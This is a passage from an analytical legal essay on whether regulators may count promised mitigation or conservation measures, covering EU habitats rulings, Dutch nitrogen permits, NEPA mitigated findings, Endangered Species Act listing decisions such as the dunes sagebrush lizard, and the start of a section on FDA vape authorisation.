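Promised measures can count in the full assessment if the evidence for them is good enough. The authority must have no reasonable scientific doubt that the project will not harm the site's integrity. This standard is far stricter than the expected-value test in the tank example, where an 85 percent chance of getting the leak detectors was enough.

The Dutch experience with nitrogen shows how strict this rule is. Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs, where it lets common plants crowd out rare ones. Many Dutch sites were already receiving more than they could take without damage. Under a national programme for 2015 to 2021, officials carried out a single nationwide assessment. They predicted that nitrogen would fall because of cleaner barns, restoration work and a general downward trend, and they relied on that predicted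 fall to issue permits to farms and other projects.

Environmental groups challenged permits for six livestock farms. According to a presentation for the EUFJE, a forum of European judges who hear environmental cases, an expert report had concluded that nobody could be sure which measures officials would carry out, when, or with what results.

The CJEU ruled on the programme in November 2018. According to Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*, the court held that an assessment may not take account of conservation measures, measures adopted for the programme, or "autonomous" measures outside it, if their benefits "are not certain at the time of that assessment".

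As the tank table showed, counting reductions that will happen anyway does not create a loop, but the CJEU also required certainty. Dutch officials could not count a fall in nitrogen until they were certain of it, even if it would happen whether or not a farm got its permit.

Every assessment is a forecast, but Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the CJEU on the case, distinguished predicting what a new barn will do to a bog from predicting what next year's restoration will do. She argued that the first forecast is unavoidable, because the barn does not exist yet and somebody must decide whether to allow it. The second is avoidable, because the state can restore the bog, measure the result and then issue permits. This is a better argument than EPA's 2009 claim that forecasting human responses lay outside its competence, since it explains why officials may forecast one thing and not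 another. However, it assumes that delay is inexpensive, which was not true for Dutch builders.

Kokott also warned against treating an improvement as room for new pollution. Suppose an active raised bog can tolerate 7 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year and receives 10. The programme cuts that to 9, and a farmer asks to build a barn that would add half a kilogram. The bog would then receive 9.5, which is less than before but still more than it can tolerate, and the extra half kilogram would add to the damage. On her approach, the farmer has to wait until the total, including the barn's contribution, is below 7.

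Dutch officials had promised to monitor the programme's results and adjust it, but Kokott considered this insufficient because the authority must have no reasonable doubt when it gives permission. She pointed to an earlier case about a German power plant whose cooling system would kill fish. The operator relied on a fish ladder to make up for the losses, but the CJEU refused to take it into account because nobody could show that it worked when the authorities approved the plant.

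Kokott was more willing to accept exemptions for very small amounts of nitrogen. The programme let some projects go ahead without a permit if they added less than a threshold of between 0.05 and 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year. One mol is about 14 grams, or 0.2 percent of what a raised bog can tolerate. She thought science might justify such thresholds, but left the Dutch courts to decide whether it did. Such an exemption depends on p × h being small, so it doesn't rely on promised measures.

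The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled against the permit system in 2019. The government then exempted construction work from nitrogen permits, relying on further measures it had planned. The Council of State struck down the exemption too, as Dutch News' *Setback for government as Council of State throws out new nitrogen rules* (2022) reported. By then, according to Industry & Energy, the authorities had not implemented the vast majority of the proposed measures, and some depended on business owners' choices.

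### Repairing harm and preventing it

Even a measure that is certain to be carried out may be the wrong kind. In *Grace and Sweetman*, also from 2018, developers wanted to build a wind farm in an Irish area that the state protects for the hen harrier, a bird of prey. The Irish Examiner's *EU's top court to rule on Tipperary wind farm planning* put the number of turbines at 16. Harriers hunt over open ground and young plantations, so the good hunting land moves around the site as foresters fell and replant. The developers had a five-year plan to manage the land so that the total area of good habitat would not shrink and might grow. The Irish planning board gave permission on that basis.

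The CJEU held that the board could not count this part of the plan in the appropriate assessment. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Planning update mitigating measures in projects like hens teeth* explains that the assessment may count protective measures that avoid or reduce a project's direct harm, if it is sufficiently certain that they will work, but not measures that compensate for the harm. Compensatory measures matter only if the assessment is negative and the developer still seeks permission on the grounds that there is no alternative and the public interest is overriding.

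In the solvent tank example, leak detectors are mitigation because they keep solvent away from people. A new clinic for the injured would be compensation because it wouldn't prevent the leak, even if it did more good overall.

The hen harrier is a harder case than the clinic because its habitat was going to move anyway. If foresters clear one hillside as turbines spoil another, the birds may be no worse off. The CJEU's ruling protects particular places more than the total amount of habitat, and one can reasonably think that the total matters more to harriers. The best defence of the ruling is that new habitat is hard to predict. A turbine displaces birds as soon as it starts turning, whereas a restored hillside may take years to attract any, and some hillsides never do.

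### When is a safeguard just part of the design?

If promised measures cannot count at screening, the definition of a promised measure matters a great deal. Every building has a roof and drains, for example, so nobody would screen a housing estate as if it had none.

The CJEU's *Eco Advocacy* (2023) concerned 320 homes in Trim, an Irish town near the protected River Boyne. Rainwater from the estate would pass through a separator that removes contaminants, collect in underground tanks, and drain into a stream about 100 metres away that feeds the river. The Irish planning board decided at the screening stage that the estate did not need a full assessment. It regarded the drainage system as a standard feature of such estates and not as mitigation.

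The CJEU accepted this reasoning, subject to checks by the Irish court. Authorities may consider features that reduce harm if the developer included them as standard features required for all projects of the same type, and not to protect the site. The county's development plan appeared to require this sort of drainage everywhere.

The distinction makes more sense as a rule about evidence than as one about effects on the river, since a separator removes just as much oil whatever its designer had in mind. A developer who adds a special silt fence beside a mussel bed shows concern about the mussels, but installing the drains required on every estate shows no such concern. That answers paragraph 35 of *People Over Wind*. A general requirement also makes q high, because the council will insist on the drains. The concern in paragraph 37 remains, however, because nobody will examine e, and drains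 that are good enough for an ordinary stream may be too weak for one that feeds a protected river.

The judges dealt with part of that concern in the same case. An authority that decides against a full assessment must explain why it was certain beyond reasonable scientific doubt, despite contrary opinions, that the project would not have a significant effect. In July 2026 the CJEU made screening a little harder again. William Fry's *European Court Issues Key Ruling on AA and AA Screening* explains that authorities must consider a site's conservation objectives when judging whether a project is likely to affect it significantly, so Ireland's planning board had no valid basis for that judgment where the state had not set any objectives.

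English judges had drawn a similar line before *Eco Advocacy*. In the *Langton* case of 2018, a campaigner objected to licences for culling badgers near a protected bird site. The licences barred culling close to the site or at certain times of year. Dunn and Ashwell, in *Habitats Directive*, report that the judge treated those limits as "integral features of the project" and thought it "contrary to common sense" to assess culling at times and places where nobody had proposed to cull. That seems right, and it suggests a useful test, which is whether a measure makes the project smaller by keeping it away from the birds or lets it go near them in reliance on a safeguard that has to work.

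Dunn and Ashwell also foresaw that developers would try to give protective measures a second purpose so that they could pass as part of the design. For example, a developer could call a pond that catches silt a "landscape feature". *Eco Advocacy* makes this harder than a pure test of purpose would, because the feature must be standard for all projects of that type.

In December 2024, the Dutch Council of State used the same reasoning to end another way of avoiding a full assessment. Companies had been allowed to subtract old emissions from new ones at screening, and they needed no permit if the total did not rise. Stibbe's *Netherlands further locked in?* gives the example of a farm with three barns that wants a fourth and will cut emissions from two of the others. The farmer must now have the effects of all four barns assessed, and may count the cuts only in that assessment. The cuts must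 take effect before the new emissions begin. The farmer also generally cannot count a reduction that the Netherlands already needs to meet its duty to restore the site, since that would count one improvement twice.

### The American answer

The *People Over Wind* rule does not apply to all EU environmental screening. The Trim estate was also screened under the EU's general directive on environmental impact assessment, which covers many kinds of large project whether or not a protected site is nearby. That directive lets a developer describe measures that would "avoid or prevent what might otherwise have been significant adverse effects". If the authority then decides against a full assessment, it must publish those measures. An official may therefore count a promised silt fence when screening plans under this directive, but must ignore it when screening the same plans under the *People Over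 Wind* rule.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 is the American law closest to the general directive. A federal agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement before it takes or approves a major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment. Agencies usually end these shorter reviews with a "finding of no significant impact", according to the White House's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Draft Guidance* (2010), in the Federal Register. When the finding depends on promised measures, lawyers call it a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

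Under NEPA, an agency may go ahead with a project that has terrible effects once it has studied and disclosed them. Under the Habitats Directive, a negative assessment normally stops the project. American agencies and developers therefore have a legitimate reason to favor mitigated findings. If a company agrees to protect the bears in return for a shorter review, the bears get real protection, whereas an agency that prepared a full statement might have described their decline and then allowed it.

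The leading case, *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), also involved grizzly bears. The US Forest Service had approved exploratory drilling by the mining company ASARCO in a Montana wilderness where a few grizzlies lived. Federal wildlife officials warned that the drilling could endanger the bears, and the Forest Service added the protective measures they recommended. Environmental groups argued that the agency still had to write a full statement. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that a project no longer crosses the threshold of significance if the agency modifies the proposal in advance with specific measures that "completely compensate" for its possible harm.

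The D.C. Circuit treated the protective measures as part of the project whose risk the agency had to judge. This is close to the reverse of paragraph 35, where the CJEU treated the need for such measures as evidence of a risk.

In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, advised agencies to rely on mitigation for such a finding only if a law imposed it or the original proposal included it. The first condition resembles the distinction the CJEU drew forty years later in *Eco Advocacy*. The D.C. Circuit gave the advice little weight in 1982 because it was not a binding regulation.

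Other courts relaxed the test further. In *Friends of the Payette v. Horseshoe Bend Hydroelectric Co.* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that significant mitigation need not fully offset a project's harm. But judges still rejected findings when an agency could not explain why its measures would work. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt* (2001), the National Park Service wanted to increase cruise ship traffic in Alaska's Glacier Bay by 30 percent at first and possibly by 72 percent later. It admitted it did not know how the extra traffic would affect the bay's wildlife, and it relied on untested measures and further research. The Ninth Circuit ordered a full statement because the Park Service planned to raise the risk before studying it.

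The Army Corps of Engineers had a similar problem in *O'Reilly v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2007). It had approved a housing development on Louisiana wetlands after listing several potentially significant effects and stating that mitigation would deal with them. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Corps had not explained how. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit faulted a finding that relied on a nuclear waste repository that had not been built.

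In *Babbitt* and *O'Reilly* the judges were mostly testing whether the measures would work. Whether anybody would carry them out is a separate question, and one a court can't easily check, because it reviews the decision as it stood on the day the agency made it. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) complained that agencies did not always carry out their plans and, even when they did, might never monitor the results or might keep them from the public. Compliance studies can measure how common these failures are.

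The White House tried to fix both problems with the Council on Environmental Quality's *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011). Agencies were to promise only what they had the legal power to deliver and could expect to pay for. Mitigated findings were to rest on commitments written into permits or other binding documents. Agencies were also to monitor whether the measures worked and publish the results. If a measure failed while the agency still had a decision to make about the project, it was to consider further review.

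Little of that structure remains at the national level. The Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn the guidance. In 2024 it added stronger versions of the same ideas to its NEPA regulations, requiring enforceable mitigation and a monitoring plan for a mitigated finding, but in 2025 it removed all its NEPA regulations after an order from President Trump. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to require a full statement for actions with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect", but did not specify whether agencies should judge that effect with or without promised measures. Agencies now rely on the statute, their own procedures and cases such as *Cabinet Mountains*.

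The Supreme Court then made those cases harder to use against an agency. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The agency had written a full statement of more than 3,600 pages, so the Court had no reason to discuss mitigated findings. But it told judges to show "substantial deference" in NEPA cases and not to micromanage an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth. Under *Loper Bright*, judges still decide for themselves whether the statute lets an agency count mitigation at all, but they will probably now be slower to second-guess its prediction that the mitigation will work. An agency that gives no explanation, as in *O'Reilly*, should still lose, though the Park Service might now have a better chance of defending its decision on cruise ships.

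### Assessing projects that turn out to be harmless

English lawyers were among the sharpest critics of *People Over Wind*. For a decade their courts, like American ones, had let officials count promised mitigation at screening. In *Hart* (2008), a developer wanted to build 170 homes near heathland where rare birds nest on the ground, and offered a new green space to draw dog walkers away from the birds. The High Court held that officials could take the green space into account at screening. Local Government Lawyer's *The ECJ on Habitats Regulations Assessments* defended that approach as "commonplace common sense" that treated the directive as an aid to decisions and "not a legal obstacle course". Cornerstone Barristers' *Mitigation measures must be IGNORED when carrying out screening assessments* (2018) pointed out that the CJEU's ruling also contradicted judgments of the Court of Appeal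 and the UK Supreme Court.

The practical complaint is that many projects now need a full assessment even though everyone expects them to pass. Pinsent Masons' *CJEU* (2018) noted that in many areas officials had regularly screened such projects out. Dunn and Ashwell warned that assessments take much time and money, and reported a fear that developers would stop thinking about mitigation early. That fear seems exaggerated, because a developer who needs the measures to pass the assessment still has good reason to plan them, though less to gain by doing so.

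Porthos is a better example for the critics. This Dutch climate project will store carbon dioxide from Rotterdam's industry under the North Sea. Its builders had relied on the construction exemption. When the Council of State struck that down in November 2022, the authorities had to assess the project's own nitrogen emissions, as Loyens & Loeff's *Porthos project* describes. The assessment found no significant harm, and the project got the go-ahead in August 2023, after nine more months in court over temporary emissions from building work.

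Whether such delays are worthwhile depends on what full assessments cost and how much damage they prevent, and nobody in these cases had those figures. Suppose a full assessment costs £40,000 and one project in fifty would have done serious damage because its promised measures were inadequate. If the assessments catch every such project, preventing each failure costs £2 million. That would be worth paying to protect the last 300 mussels of their kind, but not a common pond. The Habitats Directive covers only sites that a government has already identified as valuable, so the strict rule is easier to defend there than it would be for every site in Europe. Authorities can also keep an assessment short where the measures are familiar, since a green space of the *Hart* type does not need new research every time.

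### England lets the future count

In the High Court case *Crest Nicholson Operations Ltd v Secretary of State for Housing* (2025), a housebuilder challenged a condition on its planning permission. A planning inspector had been unable to rule out that pumping groundwater at Hardham, in Sussex, would go on harming protected habitats. Crest Nicholson argued that the inspector should not have based this doubt on uncertainty about what the Environment Agency and the local water company would do, because both could be expected to meet their legal obligations. A legal duty does raise q, but it is much weaker evidence of when a water company will stop pumping, or whether the wetland will recover once it does.

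For some projects, Parliament has gone further than this argument. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 leaves the *People Over Wind* rule in place for ordinary cases but creates an alternative. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, can draw up an "environmental delivery plan" for a particular area and a particular harm, such as nutrient pollution from new homes. The plan lists conservation measures and sets a levy to fund them. Once a developer has committed to pay the levy, the planning authority disregards that harm when it assesses the project.

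A minister may approve a plan only if the measures will "materially outweigh" the harm to each protected feature by the plan's end date, which can be up to ten years away. Houses may therefore be built years before a new wetland starts to filter the river. Some measures may also be at a different site from the damage. Under the Act, English officials can do versions of two things that led authorities elsewhere to lose in court. Dutch officials lost the nitrogen cases because they relied on uncertain future benefits when they issued permits, and the Irish planning board lost *Grace and Sweetman* because it counted new habitat against the loss of old.

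Ministers' first draft was even looser, requiring only that the measures were "likely" to be sufficient. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's official watchdog, advised that the bill would reduce existing legal protection. The government then tightened the test and required plans to include back-up measures in case the first ones fail.

There is a good case for pooling the money. One public body that builds a large wetland in the right place may achieve more than fifty small estates each buying its own patch of reeds. Natural England also has no houses to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to exaggerate what the wetland will do. But q now depends on whether Natural England can find the land, hire the staff and raise enough from the levy. The county's plan for a fire station near the solvent tank raised the same kind of problem. If Natural England cannot deliver the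 wetland, people will already be living in the houses when the back-up measures are needed, and those measures will also require land and money.

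## Can promised conservation keep a species off the endangered list?

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is the American law that most openly lets officials count measures not yet taken. When deciding whether a species is in danger of extinction, they may give credit for a plan to protect it, even if the work has not begun.

Once officials list a species as endangered, killing, harming or capturing it is illegal, with narrow exceptions. Federal agencies must also make sure that nothing they fund or approve is likely to jeopardise its survival. Landowners and oil companies therefore have a strong reason to offer conservation before officials decide whether to list a species. Officials have a reason to welcome these offers, because saving a species usually costs less while it is still fairly common.

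### What "being made" means

The Endangered Species Act defines an endangered species as one "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range" and a threatened species as one likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future". The Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether to list land animals, and the National Marine Fisheries Service decides whether to list ocean species and salmon.

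Both agencies must consider five factors: damage to habitat, overuse by people, disease or predation, "the inadequacy of existing regulatory mechanisms", and anything else that affects the species' survival. They may use only the best available scientific and commercial data, and must first take account of "those efforts, if any, being made by any State or foreign nation" to protect the species.

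The Endangered Species Act plainly requires officials to count some efforts to protect a species, and the dispute is over which ones. The sentence of the Clean Air Act behind the 2009 climate finding has no such requirement. A state that is fencing cattle out of a stream is making an effort. It is less clear whether a state that has signed an agreement to build the fence next year is making one. The present tense of "being made" suggests it is not, and so does the word "existing" in the factor about regulation. But officials cannot say whether a species is "likely to become" endangered without predicting what people will do.

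### Judges refuse to wait for a plan

The first important rulings concerned the Queen Charlotte goshawk, a large bird that hunts in old forest, and the Alexander Archipelago wolf, which eats mainly deer. Both depended on old trees that loggers were cutting in Alaska's Tongass National Forest. The US Forest Service had been considering major revisions to its logging plan since 1987. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to list either animal. It admitted that the wolf's long-term survival was "seriously imperiled" without significant changes to the logging plan, but it expected the Forest Service to make those changes.

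A federal judge set aside both refusals in the autumn of 1996. In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt*, Sporkin (1996) held that officials "cannot use promises of proposed future actions as an excuse" for not deciding on the existing record. Two weeks later, in *Biodiversity Legal Foundation v. Babbitt*, Sporkin (1996) said the same about the wolf. He told the agency to judge both animals under the current logging plan, and pointed out that it could delist them if the Forest Service later protected them. The wolf case also suggests why a promise might appeal to officials. The agency's field office had recommended listing, but a briefing paper described refusing as the "least controversial option" with Alaska's members of Congress.

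Neither animal got onto the list as a result. The Forest Service published a new logging plan in May 1997, and that August the Fish and Wildlife Service again decided not to list the goshawk. It turned down the wolf again later that year, predicting that the declining population would stabilise at an "acceptable" level, according to the *Action timeline* of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that often sues over listings. Sporkin's ruling still made a practical difference for the goshawk, because officials could now assess a published plan and their critics could challenge that assessment, as they did in 1998.

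More than a million coastal coho salmon returned to Oregon to spawn each year in the early 1900s, but fewer than 40,000 did so in 1991 and 1992. In 1995 the fisheries agency proposed to list them as threatened. Oregon's governor responded with a restoration plan, and in April 1997 the agency dropped its proposal. Under an agreement with the agency, the state would consider stricter forestry rules and make any necessary changes by June 1999. Either side could cancel the agreement on 30 days' notice.

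Most of the agency's scientists had thought the salmon were likely to become endangered if present conditions continued. They split about evenly when they assumed that Oregon would fully carry out its reforms of fishing and hatcheries, so even with q set at 1, they could not agree that e was high enough. Other staff reviewed the plan's habitat measures against 17 causes of decline, and gave the plan a low chance of reversing 11 of them and a moderate chance of reversing the other six.

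The agency nevertheless concluded that the salmon were unlikely to become endangered before Oregon adopted better habitat measures. Magistrate Judge Stewart (1998), in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Daley*, ruled that this was the wrong test. That period was about two years, but the agency's lawyers accepted that the "foreseeable future" for coho was about 30 years. She also held that officials must give no weight to future efforts, because Congress referred to efforts "being made". They must also give no weight to voluntary efforts, because nobody can enforce them.

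Her best argument was that officials list a species to compel the changes that will save it. If the salmon would become endangered unless Oregon changed its laws, they were already threatened. Using the expected changes as a reason not to list the salmon is circular, as it was with the leak detectors on the solvent tank.

Her reasoning about voluntary measures is weaker. She called them "necessarily speculative", but a voluntary programme with ten years of good results is less speculative than a new regulation that nobody has tried to enforce. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed the salmon that August but insisted that her reading of the Act was wrong. Oregon and the federal government later dropped their appeal, as Earthjustice's *Oregon and Federal Government Drop Appeal to Block Coho Salmon Listing* reported, so the appeals court never reviewed her reading.

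Stewart also described a 1997 Texas ruling about the Barton Springs salamander, in which the judge rejected a conservation agreement because there were no assurances about whether or when anyone would carry out the measures, or whether the measures would work. Agencies could overcome that objection with better evidence, but not Stewart's, because an effort that has not started is not "being made" even if it is certain to happen.

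### Two tests for a promise

In their *Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts When Making Listing Decisions* (2003), the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service agreed that they could not rely on speculative promises. But they argued that a listing decision is a prediction, so it has to consider future actions that help a species as well as those that harm it. If officials can list a lizard because of expected drilling in its habitat, it seems odd for them to ignore a firm plan to prevent that drilling.

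The argument from symmetry is a good one, but officials can treat forecasts of drilling and conservation alike only if they have checked what will keep a company to its conservation plan. A company may plan to protect the lizard only to prevent the listing, and could lose interest once it succeeds, whereas a company that plans an oil well expects to make money from it whether or not officials list the lizard.

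The policy applies to conservation efforts in a written agreement or plan that have not begun or have not yet shown results. Officials use nine criteria to judge how certain it is that an effort will be carried out. They ask who will do the work, with what staff and money, and whether those people have the legal authority. The plan must have a timetable, and any regulations it needs must already be in place. If it depends on volunteers, officials need a high level of certainty that enough will take part. The agencies said that funding for at least the first year should be secure, with documents showing a commitment to find the rest, such as a written undertaking from a senior state official.

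Six more criteria cover how certain a plan is to work. The plan should explain how it reduces each threat, set dated objectives, and list the steps for reaching them. It needs measurable, scientifically valid signs of success and someone to monitor and report on them. The people running it should adjust their methods as they learn what works.

These criteria correspond to q and e in the tank formula, but the policy does not multiply them. An effort that fails either test cannot help justify a refusal to list, whereas the formula would give partial credit to a measure with an even chance of being carried out. The policy therefore prevents many weak promises from adding up to a reason not to list a species. But officials treat an effort that passes as having already improved the species' condition, which is risky when a species depends on several efforts. If an animal needs five independent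 measures and each is 90 percent certain to be carried out, the chance that all five will be is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The policy tells officials to evaluate each effort individually and gives them no method for combining the odds.

The policy also does not define how much certainty is enough. When one commenter asked for a numerical standard, the agencies gave examples of documents they would find convincing. Others objected that the promises did not have to be binding commitments. The agencies answered that a high level of certainty was sufficient, and that a broken promise would count as new information. They also denied that the policy was "a way to avoid listing", but estimated in the same document that the Fish and Wildlife Service would receive six agreements a year meant to make listing unnecessary, and that four would succeed.

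If officials decline to list a species partly because of a promised conservation plan, they must track the plan and reconsider their decision if the parties fall behind schedule, miss their objectives or fail to respond to a growing threat. They can then propose a listing or, in urgent cases, impose one by an emergency rule. A commenter suggested that officials should be more willing to trust a plan because they can list the species later. The agencies disagreed, saying that they do not make listing decisions "based on our ability to change our decisions". They were right, because otherwise officials could use that ability to justify relying on almost any optimistic forecast.

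### The lizard and the oil companies

The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only in sand dunes held together by shinnery oak, a low shrub, in south-eastern New Mexico and western Texas. Part of that habitat lies in the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States. Drilling and weedkiller had removed much of the oak, and in December 2010 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the lizard as endangered. Some landowners and companies in New Mexico had already signed voluntary conservation agreements. The agency thought these might be promising but noted that Texas had nothing similar.

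Texas soon had its own plan, which the state comptroller, oil companies, landowners and farming interests worked out with the agency. Companies that joined had to keep new development out of the lizard's habitat where feasible and offset any damage they could not avoid. The plan capped total habitat loss at 1 percent in the first three years and 10 percent over 30 years. In return, the agency assured members that it would not impose further restrictions on their land if it later listed the lizard.

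In June 2012 the agency withdrew its proposal. By then, companies and landowners had enrolled 71 percent of the Texas habitat, and various protections covered 95 percent of the habitat in New Mexico. Surveyors had also found lizards at 28 new sites in Texas. But the agency acknowledged that without the agreements, it expected the threat from oil and gas to continue.

Conservation groups challenged the withdrawal and lost, first before a district judge and then in the D.C. Circuit. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell*, Judge Rogers (2016) reviewed the Texas plan against the 2003 criteria for the appeals court. The plan had no implementation schedule as such, but it had limits on habitat loss at three and thirty years. The evidence on participation was strong, since members had already paid over $773,000 in fees and two big operators that had helped the New Mexico agreements succeed had also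 joined the Texas plan. New Mexico had reached 83 percent enrolment, so the agency could reasonably expect Texas to get close.

The evidence on effectiveness was weaker. Nobody knew how large a patch of dunes the lizard needed, so the agency could not show that a 1 percent loss was harmless. The judges accepted the 1 percent cap because the groups had no better data. Texas law also kept the location of enrolled properties confidential, and the agency would see only totals for each group of dunes. The judges accepted this too, because the agency could revoke the whole permit if the plan's administrator failed to monitor members properly. Rogers acknowledged that the plan "may not be foolproof" but wrote that regulatory regimes are not always foolproof either.

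The ruling did not settle the dispute over "being made." The groups had told the district judge that they were challenging only how the agency had applied the policy, so the appeals court never decided whether the Act allows officials to rely on voluntary promises. A court that takes up this question after *Loper Bright* may give the policy less weight because the agencies wrote it 30 years after the Act. The agencies could respond that they had always weighed how certain a conservation effort was.

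The groups also argued that companies would have less reason to join or stay in the plan once the agency dropped its proposal. Rogers replied that the threat of listing remained. If enrolment fell or members broke the rules, the agency could start again, and could act fast in an emergency. On this view, q stays high after a refusal to list because everyone knows the refusal is conditional. That is plausible, but it depends on how quickly officials would act.

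### Six years to replace a lost plan

Texas rescinded the plan in 2018, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico* (2026). The Center, one of the groups in the 2016 case, then petitioned again for a listing and sued in 2022. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the lizard as endangered in May 2024.

After the promise behind the refusal fell through, restoring the finding took about six years, a petition and a lawsuit. The threat that the judges had relied on in 2016 was much slower to carry out than an emergency rule would have been. The 2003 policy required the agency to reconsider if a plan failed, but set no deadline. The delay does not prove that companies rushed back into the dunes in 2018, and some of the damage was probably much older than the plan. But by 2024 the agency had concluded that oil and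 gas development had made the loss of habitat "effectively permanent", so any that the lizard lost during those years may be hard to recover.

Texas sued in September 2024. In *Texas's Complaint and Petition for Review* (2024), the state's attorney general cited voluntary conservation by state agencies, landowners and industry, and argued that the listing threatened to derail this work. Stewart thought that listing the salmon would compel conservation, whereas Texas thought a listing would drive away the people already doing it. Both can happen, because a landowner who conserves dunes out of goodwill may resent a federal order, while a driller who conserves them to avoid an order will stop once that risk has passed.

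By 2026 the agency had a new administration and no longer defended its decision. On 3 June the government told the court that the agency had made a "serious and fundamental" error by assuming that nobody could restore the habitat and by discounting experiments that "showed promise" (Stempel, 2026, *U.S. revokes endangered species listing for Permian Basin lizard*). Judge David Counts approved the settlement and removed the lizard's protection in July (FOX 7 Austin, 2026, *West Texas lizard loses endangered-species protections after court ruling*). The agency plans to decide within two years whether to list the lizard again. The Center for Biological Diversity appealed in August.

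The agency may well have made a mistake in 2024. Whether people can restore shinnery oak dunes is a question of fact, and officials should not assume the answer. But a promising experiment falls far short of the high level of certainty that the 2003 policy requires. The government told the court that its assessment of conservation efforts was incomplete and potentially inaccurate, not that the lizard was safe. That is a reason to redo the assessment.

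The settlement also leaves the lizard unprotected during the new review, the opposite of FEMA's approach to a half-built levee. Two more years of listing would have delayed the oil industry and cost it some money, unnecessarily if restoration succeeds. But if restoration fails, the lizard could lose dunes in those two years that nobody can rebuild.

### A listing undone for too little trust

The 2003 policy led to a different result for the lesser prairie-chicken, a grassland bird found in Texas and four other states. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the bird despite promised conservation, but in 2015 a Texas court vacated the listing because the agency had given those efforts too little credit. In 2016 Endangered Species Law and Policy, a legal blog, reported that the bird would stay unprotected unless the agency won an appeal or wrote a new rule.

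Together with the lizard case, this means officials can lose in court for doubting a conservation promise as well as for believing one. That is partly fair, because an agency that ignores good evidence for a plan is acting as arbitrarily as one that ignores evidence against it. But under the policy, a plan counts only if officials are highly certain that it will succeed. An agency with reasonable doubts should therefore be able to exclude a plan by explaining those doubts, without having to show that the plan will fail.

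The agency listed the bird again in 2022, this time as two separate populations, the northern one threatened and the southern one endangered. Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and an oil and gas group sued, and this listing also failed in court, for a reason unrelated to promised conservation. After the change of administration in January 2025, the agency decided that it had not properly justified treating the populations separately, according to ELR's *Texas v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025). Judge Counts vacated the listing that August and said that a "mere remand", which would have let the agency fix its reasoning while the protection continued, "would not cure this error", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal court ends protections for lesser prairie chicken* (2025) reported.

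The agency took the prairie chicken off the list in February 2026 (Runnels, 2026, *Texas lizard's U.S. endangered status ends amid Paxton lawsuit*), but the case may not be over. Western Livestock Journal's *Greens may intervene in prairie chicken suit* (2026) reported in November that the Fifth Circuit had given two environmental groups the right to join the case, so they can now defend the listing that the government abandoned. The ruling could also help the lizard. The Center for Biological Diversity tried to join the lizard case in 2025, but the judge refused on the grounds that the government would defend the listing.

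### When nobody expects a listing

Recent changes have affected the rules around the 2003 policy more than the policy itself. In November 2025 the government proposed new regulations under the Endangered Species Act. The following spring a court struck down earlier changes, most of which closely resembled the new proposals, so the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expected the final versions to have a "rocky ride" in court. *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump's Endangered Species Act changes* (Pope, 2026) reported in October that the administration is also narrowing what counts as illegal "harm" to a protected animal. The narrower definition reduces the protection a listing provides but doesn't change the test for listing a species.

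Listings have also become rare. By November 2026, nearly two years into President Trump's second term, the Fish and Wildlife Service had protected only three species, all under court orders, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. These figures come from *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, which is suing the agency over the delays.

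Voluntary promises become less reliable when a listing is less likely or would impose weaker restrictions, even if the people making them are no less sincere. Suppose joining a conservation plan costs an oil company $100,000 and protects it from restrictions that would cost $1 million if officials listed the lizard. If the company sees a 30 percent chance of a listing, joining saves it an expected $300,000, so it joins. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the expected saving is only $50,000 and the company is better off staying out. A weaker definition of harm also reduces the expected saving, because the restrictions would cost less than $1 million. An agency that rarely lists species should therefore expect fewer companies to join such plans, and has less reason to cite the plans when it declines to list.

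## Must a regulator weigh the safeguards a company promises for its product?

Congress told wildlife officials to consider efforts to protect a species. Most laws on products and factories contain no such instruction, but companies still promise safeguards. For example, a vape maker says it will keep teenagers from buying its liquids, or a factory owner says the workers will wear respirators. A regulator could ignore the promise, consider it but give it little weight, or accept it as stated. In recent American cases, courts have faulted regulators mostly for ignoring promises.

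### Marketing plans that nobody read

Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company may not sell a new tobacco product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. FDA must refuse a product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To decide, FDA weighs the chance that smokers will use the product to quit against the chance that other people, in this case mostly teenagers, will take it up.

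Refusing to authorize a product differs slightly from finding that it is risky. FDA doesn't have to prove that a mango-flavoured vape is dangerous, because the vape can't be sold legally until its maker has shown that FDA should authorize it.

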